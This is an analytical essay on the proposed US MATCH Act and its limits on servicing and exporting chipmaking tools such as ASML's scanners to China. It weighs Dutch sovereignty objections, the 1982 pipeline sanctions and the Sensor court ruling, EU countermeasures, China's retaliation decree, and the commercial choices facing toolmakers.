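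In July, lawmakers moved to put the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips into the annual defence bill. China objected, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than six decades, so a measure inside it has a much better chance of passing than one that needs its own vote.

The texts that both chambers released on 8 December have identical wording on export controls. According to Stan, they return to the 150-day deadline, require a licence for servicing equipment at Chinese chip factories, exempt foreign-owned factories and expire after five years. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Joe Biden, thinks the new text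 is softer than the original but says it would still ban the use of US technology in several critical tools that companies can currently export to China.

McGuire's description suggests that the law would cover fewer tools and rely more on restricting American components. It would also be a real concession if the servicing rule required a licence but didn't require officials to refuse it, because the Commerce Department could then let ASML maintain production lines for ordinary chips. But ASML would need American permission for that work, and the Dutch government objects most to that dependence.

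Neither chamber had voted on the defence bill by 9 December, although a House vote was possible that week. Both chambers have to pass the same text before it goes to the president, and the 150 days would start only once the bill became law.

### Arguments for the bill

Supporters hope the servicing ban will work faster than a sales ban. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that takes a hard line on China, calls DUV machines the most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain. It estimates that tighter export rules and an end to servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk's doubts about whether a servicing ban would stop the fabs apply to this estimate too.

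Another argument for the MATCH Act is that a law would last longer than a regulation. A president can loosen the existing controls at any time to help trade talks with China, and the Trump administration had made no substantive update to its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment since it took office. According to ChinaTalk, the law would make the current restrictions almost impossible to change. That seems too strong, since the law would expire after five years and officials would still interpret it, but it would stop the next president from quickly trading the controls away.

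A law could also help the president negotiate. If Chinese officials demanded looser controls, the White House could reply that the law did not allow it. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent has said that a law restricting investment in China helps him in this way. A law could also make Chinese retaliation against the US less likely, because Beijing would have less to gain by punishing a president who could not change the rule. The Netherlands would not benefit in the same way, because China could still punish it for complying.

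Supporters answer the charge of coercion by pointing out that the United States has been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan since at least 2022. They see the bill as a continuation of those talks with a deadline.

### Objections and replies

The main Dutch objection is sovereignty. The government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). ChinaTalk replies that the Netherlands and Japan have already implicitly accepted American authority abroad by letting the United States use the foreign direct product rule to stop smuggling of banned tools through other countries. But stopping a smuggler in Malaysia helps enforce a restriction that the Dutch government also wants, whereas the MATCH Act would override a sale that the Dutch government had approved.

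A second objection is that a servicing ban could expose ASML or its suppliers to claims for breach of contract. Dutch MPs asked trade minister Sjoerdsma in June how likely such claims were. He grouped the question with several others and did not give an estimate. The risk would depend on each contract. Many export contracts excuse a seller if a government forbids delivery, but a Chinese customer could argue that this covers only orders from the Dutch or Chinese government, since the seller is Dutch and the work takes place in China. ASML would therefore be much safer if the Dutch government ordered the ban.

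CSIS argues that the bill would also damage trust at a bad time. The United States has imposed steep tariffs on European goods and has repeatedly threatened to take territory from a NATO ally. CSIS adds that the Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements, restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back its staff's contact with foreign governments. This is a serious practical problem because the bill gives the bureau five months to agree detailed technical rules with several countries, and the American side could cause most of the delay.

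ChinaTalk replies that allies did not break with Washington over Greenland or threats to leave NATO, and that a rule on chipmaking tools is much less important. That may be right about the alliance as a whole, but it is less convincing about export controls, which need allied customs officers to watch for suspicious shipments. An allied government could stay in NATO and still answer American requests more slowly.

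Companies might also respond by designing out American parts. Under the usual 25 per cent threshold, a company benefits from getting its controlled American content below the limit. Cutting the share from 15 per cent to 5 makes no difference if the threshold is zero. To avoid the rule, ASML would have to remove every controlled part and find chips that no American tool had helped to make. It can't do this soon, particularly since it uses lasers from Cymer, its American subsidiary. The broad rule therefore gives companies more reason to build an entirely separate supply chain. Chinese companies already aim to do this, and European and Japanese governments might start paying for one too if Washington used the rule often.

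### The Siberian pipeline and the Sensor judgment

In December 1981 Poland's communist government imposed martial law. Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and barred American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries, and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences.

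European governments objected that they had contracts to fulfil and wanted the gas. The European Community argued that goods and technology have no nationality, so a country cannot control what foreigners do with them abroad just because they came from that country. France and Britain ordered companies to honour their contracts, and the United States retaliated by cutting several of those companies off from American supplies.

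One dispute reached a court in The Hague. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to sell 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, to Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles, a French company. The buyer intended them for the Soviet Union. Sensor said in July that the American rules prevented delivery, and the buyer sued.

The court ruled for the buyer on 17 September. It found that Dutch law governed the contract, and then asked whether international law gave the United States any basis for regulating the sale:

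- nationality: a state may regulate its own companies, but Sensor was Dutch because it was founded and based in the Netherlands
- protection: a state may act against conduct abroad that threatens its security, but an American foreign policy goal was not enough
- effects: a state may act against conduct abroad that causes direct harm on its territory, but sending geophones to the Soviet Union did not

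The judge ordered Sensor to deliver by 18 October or pay 10,000 guilders a day, about 4,500 euros. Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions on 13 November, 148 days after extending them.

The Sensor judgment would help a Chinese customer that sued ASML in the Netherlands over a broken service contract. Unlike Sensor, ASML has no American parent. The customer could also cite EU law, which now lets courts take account of mandatory rules in the country where a contract is performed, which for repairs in Shanghai is China. The United States would have a stronger argument that it was protecting its own security, because it could link chips to weapons more directly than it linked geophones to its security. It could also point to the American parts in ASML's machines, an issue that did not decide the Sensor case. The ruling came from a lower court in urgent proceedings, so a judge today could reach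 a different conclusion.

Winning in court would not solve ASML's problem. Even if a Dutch judge ordered the company to repair a scanner, the judge couldn't make the United States supply ASML with lasers.

ChinaTalk sees two other differences from 1982. Reagan consulted little before acting, whereas the talks on chipmaking tools have lasted for years. European leaders also thought the pipeline was vital because it would reduce their dependence on OPEC oil and gas, but the MATCH Act mainly threatens particular companies. The second point is weaker for the Netherlands because ASML is so important to its economy.

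The most important difference may be that Reagan could end the pipeline sanctions by himself, whereas the original House bill would require officials to extend controls to any ally that missed the deadline. That duty would end only if the ally complied, the requirement expired or Congress passed a new law. The president could still enforce the rule weakly, and ChinaTalk expects the administration to do little more than the minimum on spare parts. But ASML could hardly base its business plans on weak enforcement.

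### What the European Union could do

The EU's 1996 blocking statute lists certain foreign laws in an annex and forbids European companies to comply with them. European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws, and companies can sue to recover losses the laws cause. The annex originally covered American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. In 2018 the European Commission added the sanctions on Iran that the United States was reimposing after leaving the nuclear agreement.

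If the Commission added the MATCH Act, ASML would not be allowed to stop servicing a fab in Shanghai in order to comply with American law. It could still refuse to sell the fab a new scanner for ordinary business reasons, and in 2026 it could truthfully say that demand exceeded its capacity. Abandoning an existing service contract would be harder to explain. The fab could ask a Dutch court to enforce the contract, much as the French buyer did in the Sensor case.

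This protection would expose ASML to European penalties if it obeyed Washington and American penalties if it didn't. However, the statute lets the Commission authorise a company to comply with a foreign law if disobeying it would seriously damage the company's interests or those of the EU. Losing American technology would clearly qualify. In a 2021 case about a German telephone company that had cancelled an Iranian bank's contracts, the EU's Court of Justice also told national courts to consider whether the statute would cause a company disproportionate loss.

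The EU's blocking statute did not stop many large European companies from leaving Iran after 2018, because they valued their American business more. Adding the MATCH Act to the statute would express strong opposition and might help European negotiators, but ASML would probably ask for an exemption within days.

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, targets the foreign government instead of the European company. It applies when another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a policy. The MATCH Act fits this definition closely, since it would impose controls on Dutch exports unless the Netherlands changes its licensing rules. The US government would reply that it was protecting its security and regulating American technology.

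The Commission first investigates, which should take no more than four months. EU governments then normally have eight weeks to decide by qualified majority whether coercion exists, so no single country can block the decision. After trying to negotiate, the Commission can propose countermeasures such as tariffs, limits on American services, or the exclusion of American companies from public contracts.

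The investigation and the vote could take about 178 days, four weeks longer than the MATCH Act gives allies to comply. The Commission could start sooner because the instrument covers threats. Its best countermeasure might be to restrict exports of ASML's scanners to the United States. American fabs need the scanners, so this would quickly get Washington's attention. It might also be the most painful option, because ASML would lose sales in one large market to defend its sales in another.

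### China's decree and the company caught in between

China has prepared its own response, a decree on countering "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction". It applies to foreign laws that China believes break international law and harm its sovereignty, security or development, or the rights of its citizens and organisations. Sjoerdsma explained in June that the decree allows countermeasures, some of which can apply outside China. Because China's planned list would cover individuals as well as organisations, a manager in Shanghai who told engineers to leave a fab could be at personal risk.

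In April 2026 China also issued regulations on supply chain security. According to CSIS, these combine existing powers over exports and sanctions into one system. China could use them to withhold materials from a foreign toolmaker, and wouldn't have to limit its response to the company's business in China.

Suppose the United States orders ASML to stop servicing SMIC's scanners, the Dutch government has imposed no such ban, and China threatens to punish ASML if it obeys. ASML expects sales of about 44.5 billion euros in 2026, with roughly 9 billion from China. It could lose at most that 9 billion in China by obeying Washington, but if it obeys Beijing instead, it risks losing the American technology it needs for nearly all its sales.

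On these figures, ASML should obey Washington if it thinks the chance of being cut off is above about 20 per cent, because 9 billion euros is about 20 per cent of 44.5 billion. If China also blocked magnets, and this cost ASML two months of sales, or 7.4 billion euros, the break-even chance would rise to about 37 per cent. Customers would probably wait for some of those machines, so the true figure would be lower. ASML would also have to consider what each government might do in later years, but losing American technology would still be harder to survive.

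A smaller supplier might make the opposite choice. A hypothetical Japanese company that makes spare parts with little American technology and earns 60 per cent of its revenue from Chinese fabs would lose that 60 per cent if it obeyed Washington. If it kept selling to China, it would lose at most the other 40 per cent, even if the United States drove away all its other customers. The American threat would therefore work best on the large toolmakers, and Chinese fabs could look for parts from smaller companies that would lose more revenue by leaving China than by defying Washington.
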